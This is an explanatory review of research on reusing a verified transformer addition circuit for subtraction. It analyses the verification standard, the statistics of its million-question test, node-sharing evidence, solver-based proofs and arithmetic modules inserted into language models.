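# Reusing a verified addition circuit for subtraction in a larger transformer (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024)

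## What the paper set out to do and what it counts as verified

In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small neural network to add whole numbers and worked out how it did this. They then copied its weights into a larger untrained network and trained that network to add and subtract. The larger network got almost every question right and used most of the copied parts for subtraction. They argued that reusing parts that have already been checked could make bigger models easier to check. They did not call the larger network verified by their own standard, because they had not fully worked out its algorithm.

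The paper is a study in mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out the procedure that a trained network's weights implement. Training sets these weights automatically, with no explanation of what they do. Many researchers in the field study toy models trained on one narrow task, where a complete account looks achievable. Arithmetic suits this well because everyone agrees on the right answers and the rules that produce them.

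### How a transformer does a sum

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, takes a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. In these models each digit and each sign is a token, so the question 12345+67890= fills twelve positions. The model then outputs the first digit of the answer, which is added to the sequence before the model outputs the second. This repeats until the model has produced all six digits of 080235.

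At each position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as a code for the token at that position. Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers add to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and are the only components that can do so. An MLP layer transforms the information at a single position. Each layer of a transformer consists of several heads followed by an MLP layer.

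Quirke and colleagues count a model's parts in *nodes*. A node is the computation that one attention head or one MLP layer does at one token position, so the same head at two positions counts as two nodes. A circuit is a connected set of nodes that carries out a task.

Two kinds of experiment show what a node does. In *ablation*, the experimenter replaces the node's output, usually with its average over a batch of questions, and looks at which answers go wrong. This shows that the node matters, and for which digits of the answer, but not what information it supplies. *Activation patching* gives better evidence of that. The experimenter records a node's output on one question, inserts it while the model works on a different question, and checks whether the answer changes in the predicted way. If a node signals a carry out of the hundreds column, inserting its output from a question with such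 a carry into one without should raise the thousands digit by one and leave the other digits unchanged.

### The leading digit and the one-layer model

People add from right to left, carrying as they go, but a transformer that writes its answer from left to right has to write the leading digit first. To get that digit right, it must already have computed whether a carry from the units column travels all the way up. For example, 44444+55555 is 099999, but 44444+55556 is 100000, so changing only the last digit of the question changes every digit of the answer. An incoming carry passes through a column exactly when the two digits there sum to 9, and a run of such columns is called a carry cascade.

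Quirke and Barez (2023) encountered this problem in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, with a model of one layer and three heads that adds five-digit numbers. They trained it on 1.8 million of the ten billion possible questions, too few for memorisation to explain its success. The model still added correctly when they ablated everything it had computed before the "=" sign, so the whole calculation happens in the six steps from that point on.

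Quirke and Barez argue that the model works out the thousands digit from the outputs of three heads. One head supplies the sum of the two thousands digits, ignoring carries. Another supplies whether the hundreds digits produce a carry, sum to exactly 9, or do neither. The third supplies whether the tens digits produce a carry. These outputs have 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, and Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP layer has memorised the right digit for each one, though they did not confirm this step by experiment. The ablation results fit these three roles. On questions that need no carry, removing the head that adds the thousands digits raised the average loss (the measure of error used in training) from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

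In this scheme the thousands digit depends on nothing below the tens column, so the scheme misses some carries that start in the units column. In 445+555, for example, the carry from the units passes through two columns that each sum to 9 and should make the thousands digit a 1. The authors predicted from their analysis that the model would have a high error rate on such questions, and then confirmed it. Overall the model was about 99% accurate. Quirke and colleagues later published a results table that lists 12,621 wrong answers per million for a one-layer model. The documentation of *quanta maths*, the project's code library, describes that model as very similar to the 2023 one.

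### The method, and the versions of the paper

The 2024 paper starts from this failure. Its method has five steps:

1. Train a model with two layers to add accurately, including on carry cascades.
2. Reverse-engineer the algorithm that the model has learned.
3. Copy the weights of its attention heads and MLP layers into a larger model that is otherwise untrained.
4. Train the larger model on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition.
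5. Examine which of the copied nodes the resulting "mixed" model uses, and for which kind of question.

Training in the fourth step starts from the copied weights and can change them, so the finished mixed model may not contain the same circuit that the authors analysed in the second step.

The February and July 2024 versions of the paper carry the original title, and the July version reports on 21 models. The February 2025 version, retitled *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, drops "trust", "reuse" and "verified" from the title and reports on 44 models. The October 2025 version, retitled *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, reports on 49. The July 2026 version keeps that title and reports on 46 models. It also adds causal tests and a comparison with models trained from scratch, which affect how much weight the original result deserves.

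### The known-good standard

Quirke and colleagues call a model *known-good* at a task if it meets three conditions. In the July 2024 wording, people must understand the model's algorithm and the circuits that implement it, and they must have identified and tested all possible edge cases. The model must also be 99.9999% accurate ("six nines"), meaning it makes at most one wrong prediction in a million. The February 2024 text was stricter about accuracy and required the model to do the task "one million times without error".

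A footnote in the July text defines "verified" to mean that empirical evidence supports the claim that a specific group of connected neurons "reliably and causally contributes to the model's output" in an understandable way. This is narrower than a reader from software engineering might expect, because the 2024 standard doesn't require formal verification, which would be a proof that the model answers correctly on every input in some defined set.

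The second condition is feasible only because addition has a complete mathematical description, which lets a person list the hard cases in advance. Few tasks that people give to language models come with such a list. The first condition sets no threshold for how many nodes someone must explain, or how well, before a circuit counts as understood, so two careful readers could disagree about the same model. This condition also kept the mixed models from being counted as verified. All seven reached five or six nines and contained the same sub-tasks, but Quirke, Neo and Barez did not fully understand the algorithm that joined those sub-tasks together.

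### What a million questions can show

The accuracy condition is weaker than it sounds, though it looks like the most objective of the three. If a model has a true failure rate of *p* and the test questions are independent draws, the chance of no failures in *n* questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Setting this to 2.5% gives *np* = 3.69, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. A perfect score on a million questions is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 3.69 failures per million, more than three times the one per million that six nines allows.

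A one-sided bound requires slightly fewer questions. Setting the same expression to 5% gives *np* = 3.00, so 95% confidence that the error rate is at most one per million requires about three million questions without an error.

The July 2024 version permits one error, which makes the test looser still. With one failure in a million, the two-sided interval reaches 5.57 per million. A model whose true rate is three per million would pass the July test about one time in five, compared with one time in twenty for the February test. A model with zero errors passes the July test and a model with two fails, but this difference is weak evidence that the first model is better.

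The models still add accurately. A few failures per million is a huge improvement on 12,621. But "six nines" is a test score, and the data support a somewhat weaker claim about the models.

### How often the hard cases come up

The bigger issue is which questions the million contained. Of the 100 pairs of digits, 45 sum to 10 or more and 10 sum to 9. For a carry to run through an entire five-digit sum, the units must produce a carry (probability 0.45) and each of the four columns above must sum to 9 (probability 0.1 each). That gives 0.45 × 0.1⁴, or 0.0045% of random questions. Quirke and colleagues put it at 0.002%, less than half the correct figure. The frequency falls tenfold with each extra digit, and they trained models on five, six and ten digits.

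| Digits | Chance of a full cascade | Expected number in a million random sums | Chance that the million contains none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 × 0.1⁴ | 45 | practically zero |
| 6 | 0.45 × 0.1⁵ | 4.5 | about 1% |
| 10 | 0.45 × 0.1⁹ | 0.00045 | 99.96% |

The February 2024 version has its own table of frequencies for classes of addition question, S0 to S5. The authors intended these classes to rank questions by the length of the cascade, but the frequencies match how many of the five digit pairs sum to ten or more (a binomial distribution with five trials and a probability of 0.45). In 99999+99999, for example, all five pairs produce a carry of their own and nothing cascades. About 1.8% of random questions have five such pairs, roughly 400 times the share with a full cascade. About 74% of random five-digit sums have at least two pairs that produce carries, while only about 17% contain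 a cascade of any length. Anyone who used the table to judge how thoroughly random testing covers the hard cases would be much too confident.

All of this assumes that the authors drew their test questions uniformly at random, and they may not have. They enriched the training data with rare cascades, and they built a validation set by hand that covers the edge cases and kept it out of training. Quirke, Neo and Barez claim in the README of *Verified addition*, the code repository released with the paper, that the models can answer a million successive questions correctly, but they do not state there how they chose the questions.

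The test questions for the one-layer model were probably close to uniformly random, though this is an inference from a single number, the model's failure rate. If the model fails whenever a carry has to pass through two or more columns, as the 2023 analysis suggests, its failure rate on uniformly random five-digit sums should be 3 × 0.45 × 0.1², since such a run can start in any of three columns. That is 13,500 per million, close to the 12,621 in the table. A test set heavily enriched with cascades should have produced a much higher figure. However, the model uses a different and better method for the two leading digits, which the authors did not work out. It may therefore get some cascades right, in which case a mildly enriched test set could have produced a similar failure rate.

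If the authors sampled the questions uniformly, the test was serious for five digits but much less so for ten. A five-digit model that failed on every full cascade would make about 45 errors and miss the standard by a wide margin. A ten-digit model that failed on every cascade through seven or more columns would make only about one error in seven million questions (3 × 0.45 × 0.1⁷ per question). Its accuracy would be better than six nines, and it would pass even the February test 87% of the time despite a systematic fault in its algorithm. If the authors instead included extra hard cases, the faults would be easier to catch, but the error count would no longer estimate the failure rate on ordinary sums.

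The million questions would be better spread evenly across the possible carry patterns. For carrying, each column's digit sum has three possible states (eight or less, nine, ten or more), so every ten-digit sum falls into one of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 patterns. An even spread would put about 17 questions in each pattern, including full cascades. Without such a test, the case for the ten-digit models depends on the hand-built edge cases and on whether the authors' account of the circuit is right.

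## Inserting the addition model and measuring what subtraction reuses

Quirke and colleagues inserted an accurate addition model into a larger model. The addition model had two layers with three attention heads each, and the larger model typically had three layers with four heads each. They copied the addition model's weights into the MLPs and first three heads of the larger model's first two layers. The third layer and the fourth head of each earlier layer started from random weights. They then trained the whole model on the 80/20 mixture of subtraction and addition, with extra examples of rare carries and borrows. Accuracy fell when they kept restoring the inserted weights to their original values during training.

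Quirke, Neo and Barez put the addition model in the first two layers rather than the last two because they expected this to make the new model more likely to reuse the addition circuits, and so easier to interpret. They had good reason to expect this, since heads in the first layer read the question's tokens directly, as they did in the addition model, while heads in a later layer would receive those tokens mixed with the output of an untrained layer. Which three heads of a layer receive the weights should matter much less, because all the heads in a layer read the same input and the model adds up their outputs. A high reuse count is therefore partly a result of the experimental setup.

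A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so copying a head copies it for all positions, including those where the addition model did not use it. An inserted node is any node that starts from copied weights, whether or not it belonged to the addition circuit.

### What subtraction has to compute

The addition model computes three main quantities for each column: the sum of the two digits ignoring carries (SA), whether the column produces a carry, passes one on or does neither (ST), and the correct carry once all lower digits are known (SV). Subtraction needs two sets of similar quantities, because when the first number is smaller, the model has to subtract it from the second number and write a minus sign. In this table, D and D′ are the digits of the first and second number in one column.

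| | Addition | Subtraction, positive answer | Subtraction, negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit before any carry or borrow | SA = (D + D′) mod 10 | MD = (D − D′) mod 10 | ND = (D′ − D) mod 10 |
| Column produces a carry or borrow | SC: D + D′ ≥ 10 | MB: D < D′ | NB: D > D′ |
| Column passes one on | D + D′ = 9 | D = D′ | D = D′ |
| Resolved carry or borrow | SV | MV | NV |

The glossary by Quirke and colleagues defines ND as D − D′, the same as MD. This must be a misprint, because it would make the units digit of 325 − 419 a 6 instead of a 4.

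MV is 1 if D < D′ in that column, or if the two digits are equal and MV is 1 in the column below. Otherwise it is 0. The July 2026 definition doesn't cover equal digits in the units column, which has no column below it. MV has to be 0 there, because a 1 would make the model borrow when it shouldn't and answer 190 to 325−125.

In 325−129, the units give MD = 6 and produce a borrow. The tens digits are equal, so their MD is 0. The borrow from the units turns this 0 into 9 and cascades to the hundreds, where it reduces MD = 2 to 1. The answer is +196.

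In 325−419 the first number is smaller, so the answer has the digits of 419−325, with a minus sign. The units give ND = 4 with no borrow. The tens give ND = 9 and produce a borrow, which reduces the hundreds digit from 1 to 0. The answer is −094. If the model used MD and MV instead, it would write 906, which is 1000 − 94.

The sign is the first token of the answer, so the model has to compare the two numbers before it writes any digits. The resolved borrow out of the top column is enough to do this, because if MV is 1 there, the first number is smaller. In their February 2025 version, Quirke and colleagues also describe a second route, a yes-or-no comparison of each digit pair that they call GT. As they describe it, the first number counts as larger if its top digit is larger, or failing that if its next digit is larger, and so on down. This rule gets the sign of 325−419 wrong. It counts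 325 as larger because 3 is not greater than 4 but 2 is greater than 1. A correct comparison moves down a column only when the digits are equal. Ablating the GT nodes flipped answer signs, so these nodes matter for the sign, but the tests would give the same result if the nodes were tracking all three cases: greater, equal and less.

### How the model chooses among three outputs

Many nodes in the mixed models are polysemantic, meaning they work for more than one sub-task or question class. The same node can contribute to SA, MD and ND for one column. Quirke and colleagues suggest that these three sub-tasks combine easily because each maps the same 100 digit pairs to one of ten results.

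They hypothesize that such a node outputs all three results at once. Another attention head reads the operator in the question and the sign the model has just written, which together identify the question class. An MLP layer then uses this information to keep the right result and discard the others. In a map of a sample six-digit model, the fourth head of the first layer reads both tokens for most of the answer digits. In the insertion procedure, that head starts from random weights. This makes sense because an addition model doesn't need to distinguish between operations.

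The attention patterns show where the heads read from, but not what the MLP does with the information. Perhaps no node computes three results. The shared head might only fetch the two digits, and the MLP might use them and the question class to look up the one answer it needs, which would take a table of 300 entries. The attention patterns and ablation results would be the same, because removing the head would remove the digits for all three classes.

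### Counting the shared nodes

To measure reuse, Quirke and colleagues ablated nodes in a sample mixed model and recorded which question classes lost accuracy. The model used 96 nodes, of which 48 were inserted and 48 were not. The last two columns below, calculated from their counts, give the share of each group that the model uses for each question class.

| Question class | Nodes used | Inserted | Not inserted | Share of inserted nodes used | Share of other nodes used |
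|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 61 | 42 | 19 | 88% | 40% |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 70 | 40 | 30 | 83% | 63% |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 53 | 29 | 24 | 60% | 50% |

Subtraction uses most of the inserted nodes, which the authors emphasise. But 30 of the 70 nodes for positive answers and 24 of the 53 for negative answers were not inserted, so over 40% of each subtraction circuit is new. Half of all the nodes in use were inserted, so about half of the nodes for each question class would be inserted if the class used both kinds equally. Negative-answer subtraction is close to that, with 29 of 53. Positive-answer subtraction favours the inserted nodes more clearly, though much less than addition does.

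Addition changed too. It now uses 19 nodes that were not inserted, and it no longer needs 6 of those that were.

A figure in the July 2024 version gives a total of 98 nodes, and according to its caption, 39 of the 48 inserted ones became polysemantic. If the figure and the table describe the same 48 nodes, 24 of them must serve all three classes, 15 two, and 9 one. Inserted nodes would then serve 2.3 classes on average, compared with 1.5 for the others.

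The count also depends on how much larger the mixed model is than the addition model. One six-digit mixed model had the same two layers and three heads as the addition model. It still learned both operations, with no addition failures and 5 subtraction failures per million. Every node it used had started from copied weights because it had no others, so by this measure it reused the addition model completely.

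### What insertion caused

These counts don't establish that insertion caused the sharing. A model that learns two similar tasks might share nodes between them however it was initialized, and in their July 2026 version Quirke and colleagues report that mixed models trained from scratch do share nodes between operations. A model can also learn subtraction without first learning addition, since a six-digit model with two layers and three heads, trained only on subtraction, made no errors in a million questions.

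The cleanest comparison is between two six-digit mixed models, both with three layers, four heads, 40,000 training steps and the same random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). The model trained from scratch had 1 addition failure and 0 subtraction failures in a million, and the model with insertion had none of either, which is too small a difference to separate them. They differ more in the number of nodes they use, with 80 from scratch and 98 with insertion. Two more six-digit models of this shape, trained with insertion and other seeds, used 89 and 108 nodes. Only one from-scratch model is available to compare with these three, but at this size insertion seems to have left more nodes to explain.

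The February 2025 results table allows rougher comparisons at other sizes. Each cell gives addition failures and then subtraction failures per million.

| Digits | From scratch | With insertion | Other differences in the model with insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 52 | two layers and three heads instead of three and four; different seed |
| 6 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | none |
| 7 | 2 / 6 | 4 / 1 | different seed |
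| 8 | 0 / 7 | 50 / 1,196 | different seed; 70,000 steps instead of 60,000 |
| 9 | 1 / 33 | 1 / 4 | different seed; 70,000 steps instead of 60,000 |
| 10 | 2 / 295 | 6 / 7 | three heads instead of four; different seed; 50,000 steps instead of 75,000 |
| 11 | 0 / 13 | 11,066 / 1,120 | 75,000 steps instead of 80,000 |

In that same version, Quirke and colleagues claim that insertion improves subtraction, but the table doesn't show this in general. The models with insertion made fewer subtraction errors at seven, nine and ten digits, and more at five, eight and eleven. The seven-digit difference, 1 failure against 6, could easily be due to chance. The ten-digit result is the best evidence for the claim, because the model with insertion did far better despite having fewer heads and less training.

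The eleven-digit result is the best evidence against it. The two models in that pair have the same shape and seed, and differ only slightly in training length. The model with insertion got more than 1% of additions wrong, even though its starting weights came from an addition model. Its training may have gone badly. One run per cell is too few to separate the effect of insertion from random variation between runs.

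A figure caption in the February 2025 version also gives the accuracy of the five- to eight-digit models with insertion as more than 99.999%, but the table lists subtraction accuracies of only 99.995% for the five-digit model and 99.88% for the eight-digit model.

A proper test would train several models of each kind at each size, with the same shapes and training lengths, and compare the spread of results. It should also include models that start from weights trained on an unrelated task, to show whether any benefit comes from the addition circuit or just from starting with trained weights.

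### Sharing a node and sharing a computation

Even if insertion did cause the sharing, a shared node is weaker evidence of common computation than it seems. Answering any of the three question classes requires the same two digits at about the same time, and only attention heads can fetch them. Ablation would therefore count a head that fetches these digits as shared, even if addition and subtraction had nothing else in common.

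Subtraction can reuse the addition algorithm itself, and ordinary computers do something close to this. To subtract 129 from 325, we can replace each digit of 129 with nine minus that digit, which gives 870, then add 325 + 870 + 1 = 1196 and drop the leading 1. A column of the new sum produces a carry when D > D′, passes on an incoming carry when D = D′, and does neither when D < D′. The circuit that resolves carries in addition could then also resolve borrows, with a carry now meaning that there is no borrow.

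The July 2026 tests give evidence on whether a mixed model does anything like this. A signal such as "there is a borrow" can correspond to a direction in the residual stream. Quirke and colleagues compared these directions in one model using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The borrow directions for the two subtraction classes were nearly the same, with a cosine of about 0.9. The carry direction for addition was nearly perpendicular to the borrow direction, with a cosine of about 0.21. If the model treated borrows as reversed carries, that second cosine should be near 1 or −1.

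In this model, the two kinds of subtraction seem to share a borrow signal, while addition has its own carry signal. The same node may still handle both signals, since a node can write in more than one direction. The result comes from a single model, and the same round of tests found subtraction heads that the authors' circuit map had missed.

Studies of larger language models found a similar mixture. According to *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024), a few heads matter for arithmetic, and addition and subtraction share some of them. These heads attend almost entirely to the numbers and the operator, and later MLP layers build up the answer step by step. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) identifies three heads in Meta's Llama3-8B that help with all four arithmetic operations, and others that help only with particular operations. At the last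 token of the prompt, each of the three attends to a single earlier token, as one would expect if they fetch inputs.

Other heads matter much more for some operations than for others. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) disabled the 1,024 heads of Llama-7B one at a time and tested two-digit arithmetic. Disabling one head cut accuracy on addition from 96.8% to 42.9%. Disabling another lowered accuracy by 12 points across the four operations but by only 4 on addition.

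*Circuit Compositions* (2025) tested the difference between shared parts and shared function more directly. Mondorf, Wold and Plank trained a 58-million-parameter transformer on ten string-editing operations, such as copying or reversing a string. For each operation, they searched for a circuit, a small set of neurons that could reproduce the model's output with the rest ablated. They then ran each circuit on the other operations.

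The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last items, and moving its first item to the end overlapped unusually heavily. For any two of them, about 60% of the smaller circuit was also in the larger. But they were poor substitutes for one another. When the task was to reverse a string, the swapping circuit was right only 27% of the time, compared with 96% for the reversing circuit. Mondorf and colleagues also found some evidence that circuits can be usefully combined. The circuit for repeating a string and the circuit for reversing one both failed at repeating just the last item, but a circuit made from both sets of neurons got 78% of those questions right.

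*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) gives a clear case of one computation serving two kinds of question. Exoo and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 59. Some questions give the numbers directly, and others give variables whose values appear earlier in the sequence. The model learned to add plain numbers before it learned to look up variables. For both kinds of question, nearly the same vector reaches the final MLP whenever the underlying sum is the same. Exoo and colleagues also ran the addition part alone on every pair of numbers, and it got 99.94% of them right. Their analysis of the mechanism covers one training run, but this is a better kind of evidence than a count of shared nodes because it shows that the computation works by itself.

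Their task also makes reuse easier, because looking up a variable changes where the numbers come from but the model still has to add them. Subtraction starts from the same digits and needs a different result. A mixed model can therefore share the heads that fetch the digits but may still have to learn much of the arithmetic separately.

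## Whether verification carries over to the larger model

Quirke, Neo and Barez argued in 2024 that if a larger model uses verified parts from a small model, less of the larger model remains to be verified.

In the February 2024 version, only a five-digit addition model met the known-good standard. Quirke, Neo and Barez inserted a six-digit addition model into the larger one, and some of the six-digit model's tests were still outstanding. They compared the two addition models and concluded that both use the same algorithm but implement it somewhat differently. For the hundreds digit, for example, the five-digit model partly recalculates a carry it has already worked out, while the six-digit model uses only the earlier result. Differences like this change which nodes have to be right. This gap in verification is the easiest to close, since it only takes more tests on the six-digit model.

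Copying a node's weights into the larger model doesn't guarantee that the node will behave the same way. Its behaviour depends on what it reads from the residual stream, and in the larger model a new fourth head writes to that stream in each layer. Training also changes the inserted weights, so they have to be tested again before they can be considered verified.

Of the 48 inserted nodes, 39 ended up being used for more than one question class, so at most nine can still have only their original function. The other 39 need a new explanation, as do the roughly 50 nodes that started from random weights, and together these make up nearly the whole circuit.

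Quirke and colleagues could reply that knowing the addition circuit still helps. Someone who knows which head fetched the tens digits in the addition model can test that head first in the mixed model, and can guess that it now fetches them for subtraction too. This would save work even without a guarantee that the head does the same job in both models. The argument is reasonable, but no version of the paper measures how much work is saved. One could measure this by giving two teams the same mixed model, telling only one team about the addition circuit, and counting the experiments each needs to reach an equally complete account of the model.

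In the July 2026 version of their paper, Quirke and colleagues report that accurate models share one circuit skeleton across sizes and operations. If so, a map of an addition model should help people analyse a mixed model even if the addition model's weights were never inserted into it. This may save much of the work that inserting them would save.

### Restoring the inserted weights during training

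An obvious fix is to prevent training from changing the inserted weights. Quirke and colleagues tried something close to this by copying the original weights back into the larger model every 100 training steps. In one run they restored only the attention heads, and in another they also restored the MLP layers. Both runs used four-layer models.

| Weights restored every 100 steps | Addition failures per million | Subtraction failures per million |
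|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 3 | 8 |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 17 | 3,120 |

According to the paper's summary, recopying lowered accuracy. This makes the heads-only run sound worse than it was. That run fell short of 99.9999% accuracy, but it got 99.9992% of subtractions right, which is about as good as the seven-digit model trained from scratch.

The difference between the runs makes sense if the two operations share the heads that fetch digits but need the MLP layers to do different arithmetic. Restoring the addition MLPs would then keep undoing what the model had learned about subtraction. But these are single runs, and some of the difference could be due to chance in training.

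Recopying also differs from freezing the inserted weights. Frozen weights stay the same while the rest of the model trains around them, so the finished model contains exactly the original weights. With recopying, the inserted weights drift for 100 steps while the rest of the model adapts to the drifted version. Each reset then restores the original weights, which the rest of the model no longer fits. A run of 40,000 steps would include about 400 resets. The finished model has the original weights only if training stops right after a reset.

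The errors in these runs may therefore come from the jumps rather than from a conflict between the addition circuit and subtraction, so they are weak evidence against freezing a verified circuit.

### The borrow heads that the map missed

Even if the inserted part stayed fixed, someone would still have to work out how the new parts of the model function. In the July 2026 version, the authors tested how well they had done this. They ablated every node that was not on their circuit map in two mixed models and measured what fraction of the original accuracy remained.

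| Digits | Addition | Subtraction, positive answer | Subtraction, negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.89 | about 0.5 | about 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.66 |

The map was fairly complete for addition, but for subtraction it lacked essential parts, mainly a set of heads that carry borrow information. Quirke and colleagues had built the map by ablating one node at a time and keeping the nodes whose removal caused errors. If two heads supply the same borrow, removing either one causes no errors because the other still supplies it, so neither goes on the map. The new test removes both heads at once, and the borrow is lost.

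Restoring about ten nodes brought accuracy back to at least 94% of its original level, so the map was only a few nodes short. But a loss of up to 6% is still very large compared with a standard of one error in a million. Some of the loss may come from the test itself, which replaces many outputs with averages and can give the remaining nodes combinations of inputs that never occurred in training.

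The computation needed to search directly for redundant nodes grows quickly. A six-digit model with three layers and four heads has 315 nodes that could affect an answer, which makes about 49,000 pairs and more than five million triples. Keeping only the mapped nodes is a check that takes much less computation. It shows that some nodes are missing, but not which ones.

The reuse counts in the previous section also came from ablating nodes one at a time, so the figures of 70 and 53 nodes for the two kinds of subtraction are probably too low. The true share of inserted nodes could be higher or lower than reported.

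### What a solver can check

Ablation tests cover only the combinations of nodes and questions that someone tried. A solver takes a mathematical description of a circuit and a claim about it. If the solver reaches an answer, it either proves that the claim has no counterexample or returns one.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, applied this to circuits that choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. In a model with about 8,000 parameters, the check covered all 128 inputs in the task. In a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, it covered a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. Somani checked four claims about the circuit:

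- It makes the same choice as a simple reference program on every input.
- Changes to the input that shouldn't matter don't affect the choice.
- Each connection in the circuit matters, in that removing it changes the choice on at least one input.
- No small change to the final residual stream flips the choice.

The last claim covers infinitely many possible changes, so testing examples could never establish it. In the larger model, one inequality is enough to prove it for a given prompt. Suppose the right mark's score exceeds the wrong one's by a margin *m*, and the model computes the two scores with weight vectors *u* and *v*. If each number in the residual stream changes by up to ε, the margin shrinks by at most ε × Σ|*uᵢ* − *vᵢ*|, so the model still chooses the right mark if *m* is larger than this. This held for all 1,280 prompts with ε = 0.015.

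Somani could not get this result for the larger model as originally trained. Small circuits found by ablation kept failing on a few new prompts, such as 1 of 256 in one case and 1 of 512 in another. So Somani rebuilt part of the model by removing its normalization layers, replacing attention patterns with short programs, and freezing everything outside the program heads. Somani recorded a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each frozen parameter so anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed. The proof applies to the circuit in this rebuilt model, on the listed prompts. The solver found an input outside the list on which the circuit fails.

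Before any retraining, Somani removed the two heads the circuit depended on, and the model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly by another route. In the small model, unrestricted retraining after a program was installed restored accuracy, but the model had learned to bypass the program. High accuracy after insertion is therefore poor evidence that a model relies on the inserted part. Freezing everything else during training prevents a new bypass from forming but leaves any existing one in place.

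For a guarantee about an addition circuit to survive a move into a larger model, it would have to specify:

- the exact weights, with a way to confirm that later training hasn't changed them;
- which questions it covers;
- how far the circuit's inputs can shift before it fails, since new heads will add to what it reads;
- what the circuit writes to the residual stream, and how much error later layers can tolerate;
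- when the circuit should be active, and what it does the rest of the time;
- the numerical precision of the calculation.

Someone would then have to prove that the larger model stays within these limits. For example, if the circuit tolerates input shifts of up to ε, the new heads must never cause a larger shift on any question the guarantee covers. Somani's result supplies only part of this proof, because it limits changes at the end of the circuit, not at its inputs. The 2024 tests establish no such limits.

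Somani's method would also be too slow to check every question. It handles one prompt at a time and takes about 0.04 seconds for each, so checking the two trillion possible questions for a six-digit mixed model would take about 2,500 years. A practical proof would have to group questions by their pattern of carries and borrows, and show that the circuit treats every question in each group correctly.

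### Arithmetic in large language models

Quirke, Neo and Barez proposed in 2024 inserting verified components into large language models. These models already have their own ways of adding, which look quite different from the toy model's circuit. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the sum while another works out that it ends in 5.

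*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports similar parts in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Some neurons track the last digit of the sum, others track its tens digit, and others track its remainder after division by a number such as 2. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* describes Llama3-8B's method for arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to some pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of answers that fit it.

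Language models also represent a number by its positions on several circles, as *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes. On a circle with ten steps, 36 is at step 6 and 59 is at step 9. Moving 9 steps on from step 6 ends at step 5, the last digit of the sum. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that use this kind of representation to compute sums.

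How a model splits numbers into tokens also matters. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, it determines whether the circular structure appears. The toy circuit needs one digit per token, but some language models put up to three digits in a token, so the circuit would have to be redesigned to fit them.

Insertion might still work, because a new module could operate alongside the model's own methods. But the toy results are weak evidence about what would happen in a language model, and in July 2026 Quirke and colleagues said they do not claim that their findings transfer.

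Other researchers have since put arithmetic modules into pretrained language models. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) describes some earlier attempts, in which researchers built a module by hand and then used further training to connect it to the model. Sah instead calculated all the new weights for addition, subtraction and multiplication directly, and added them to two models with three to four billion parameters, IBM's Granite 4.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Sah also widened the residual stream to give the circuit its own space.

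Sah's work shows why a guarantee for a circuit also has to cover the model around it and the numerical precision it runs in. Language models rescale the residual stream before each layer, by a factor that can vary more than 250-fold, and Sah's circuit has to cancel this rescaling. It also has to keep its numerical error below 0.5 to get carries right. Sah proved that the error stays below 0.15 in 32-bit arithmetic for the values the circuit handles. In a common 16-bit format, the worst-case bound rises to 1.43. With 16-bit arithmetic, Granite got 99.17% of 1,200 six-digit questions right and Qwen got all of them right. Both scored 100% when the added circuit ran in 32-bit arithmetic.

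In *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026), an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, wrote new heads and neurons into small language models. A gate normally keeps each new part inactive unless the model receives the right kind of question. The agent left the original weights unchanged in 54 of 55 sessions. In the ten sessions on addition, the agent could run the model only on numbers of up to 12 digits, but every finished module answered all 3,000 test questions correctly, on numbers of up to 30 digits.

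The carry cascade is still a problem for these modules. According to the agent's own reports, a run of five to eight columns that each sum to 9 can make them fail. The test could easily have missed this, because 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 30 digits would be expected to contain only about 0.3 runs of five or more such columns in total. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a known fault, much as it is for the ten-digit toy models.

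Rivadeneira Quintero also combined modules for six reasoning tasks in one model. On about a million tokens of unrelated text, the combined model's predictions were identical to the original's. This test does not prove that the modules never affect other inputs, since a question that resembles the intended one can still open a gate, and 4 of 45 modules tested individually had small side effects.

Both designs keep the new part separate from the rest of the model, whereas in the 2024 experiment training could change the inserted nodes and their function. Separation makes it easier to check that a part still works, but it also limits reuse. Rivadeneira Quintero tested the addition modules on a single wording of the question, and some modules for other tasks lost accuracy when the wording changed. By contrast, *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that Llama also uses its own addition neurons to reason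 about cyclic concepts, such as the months of the year.
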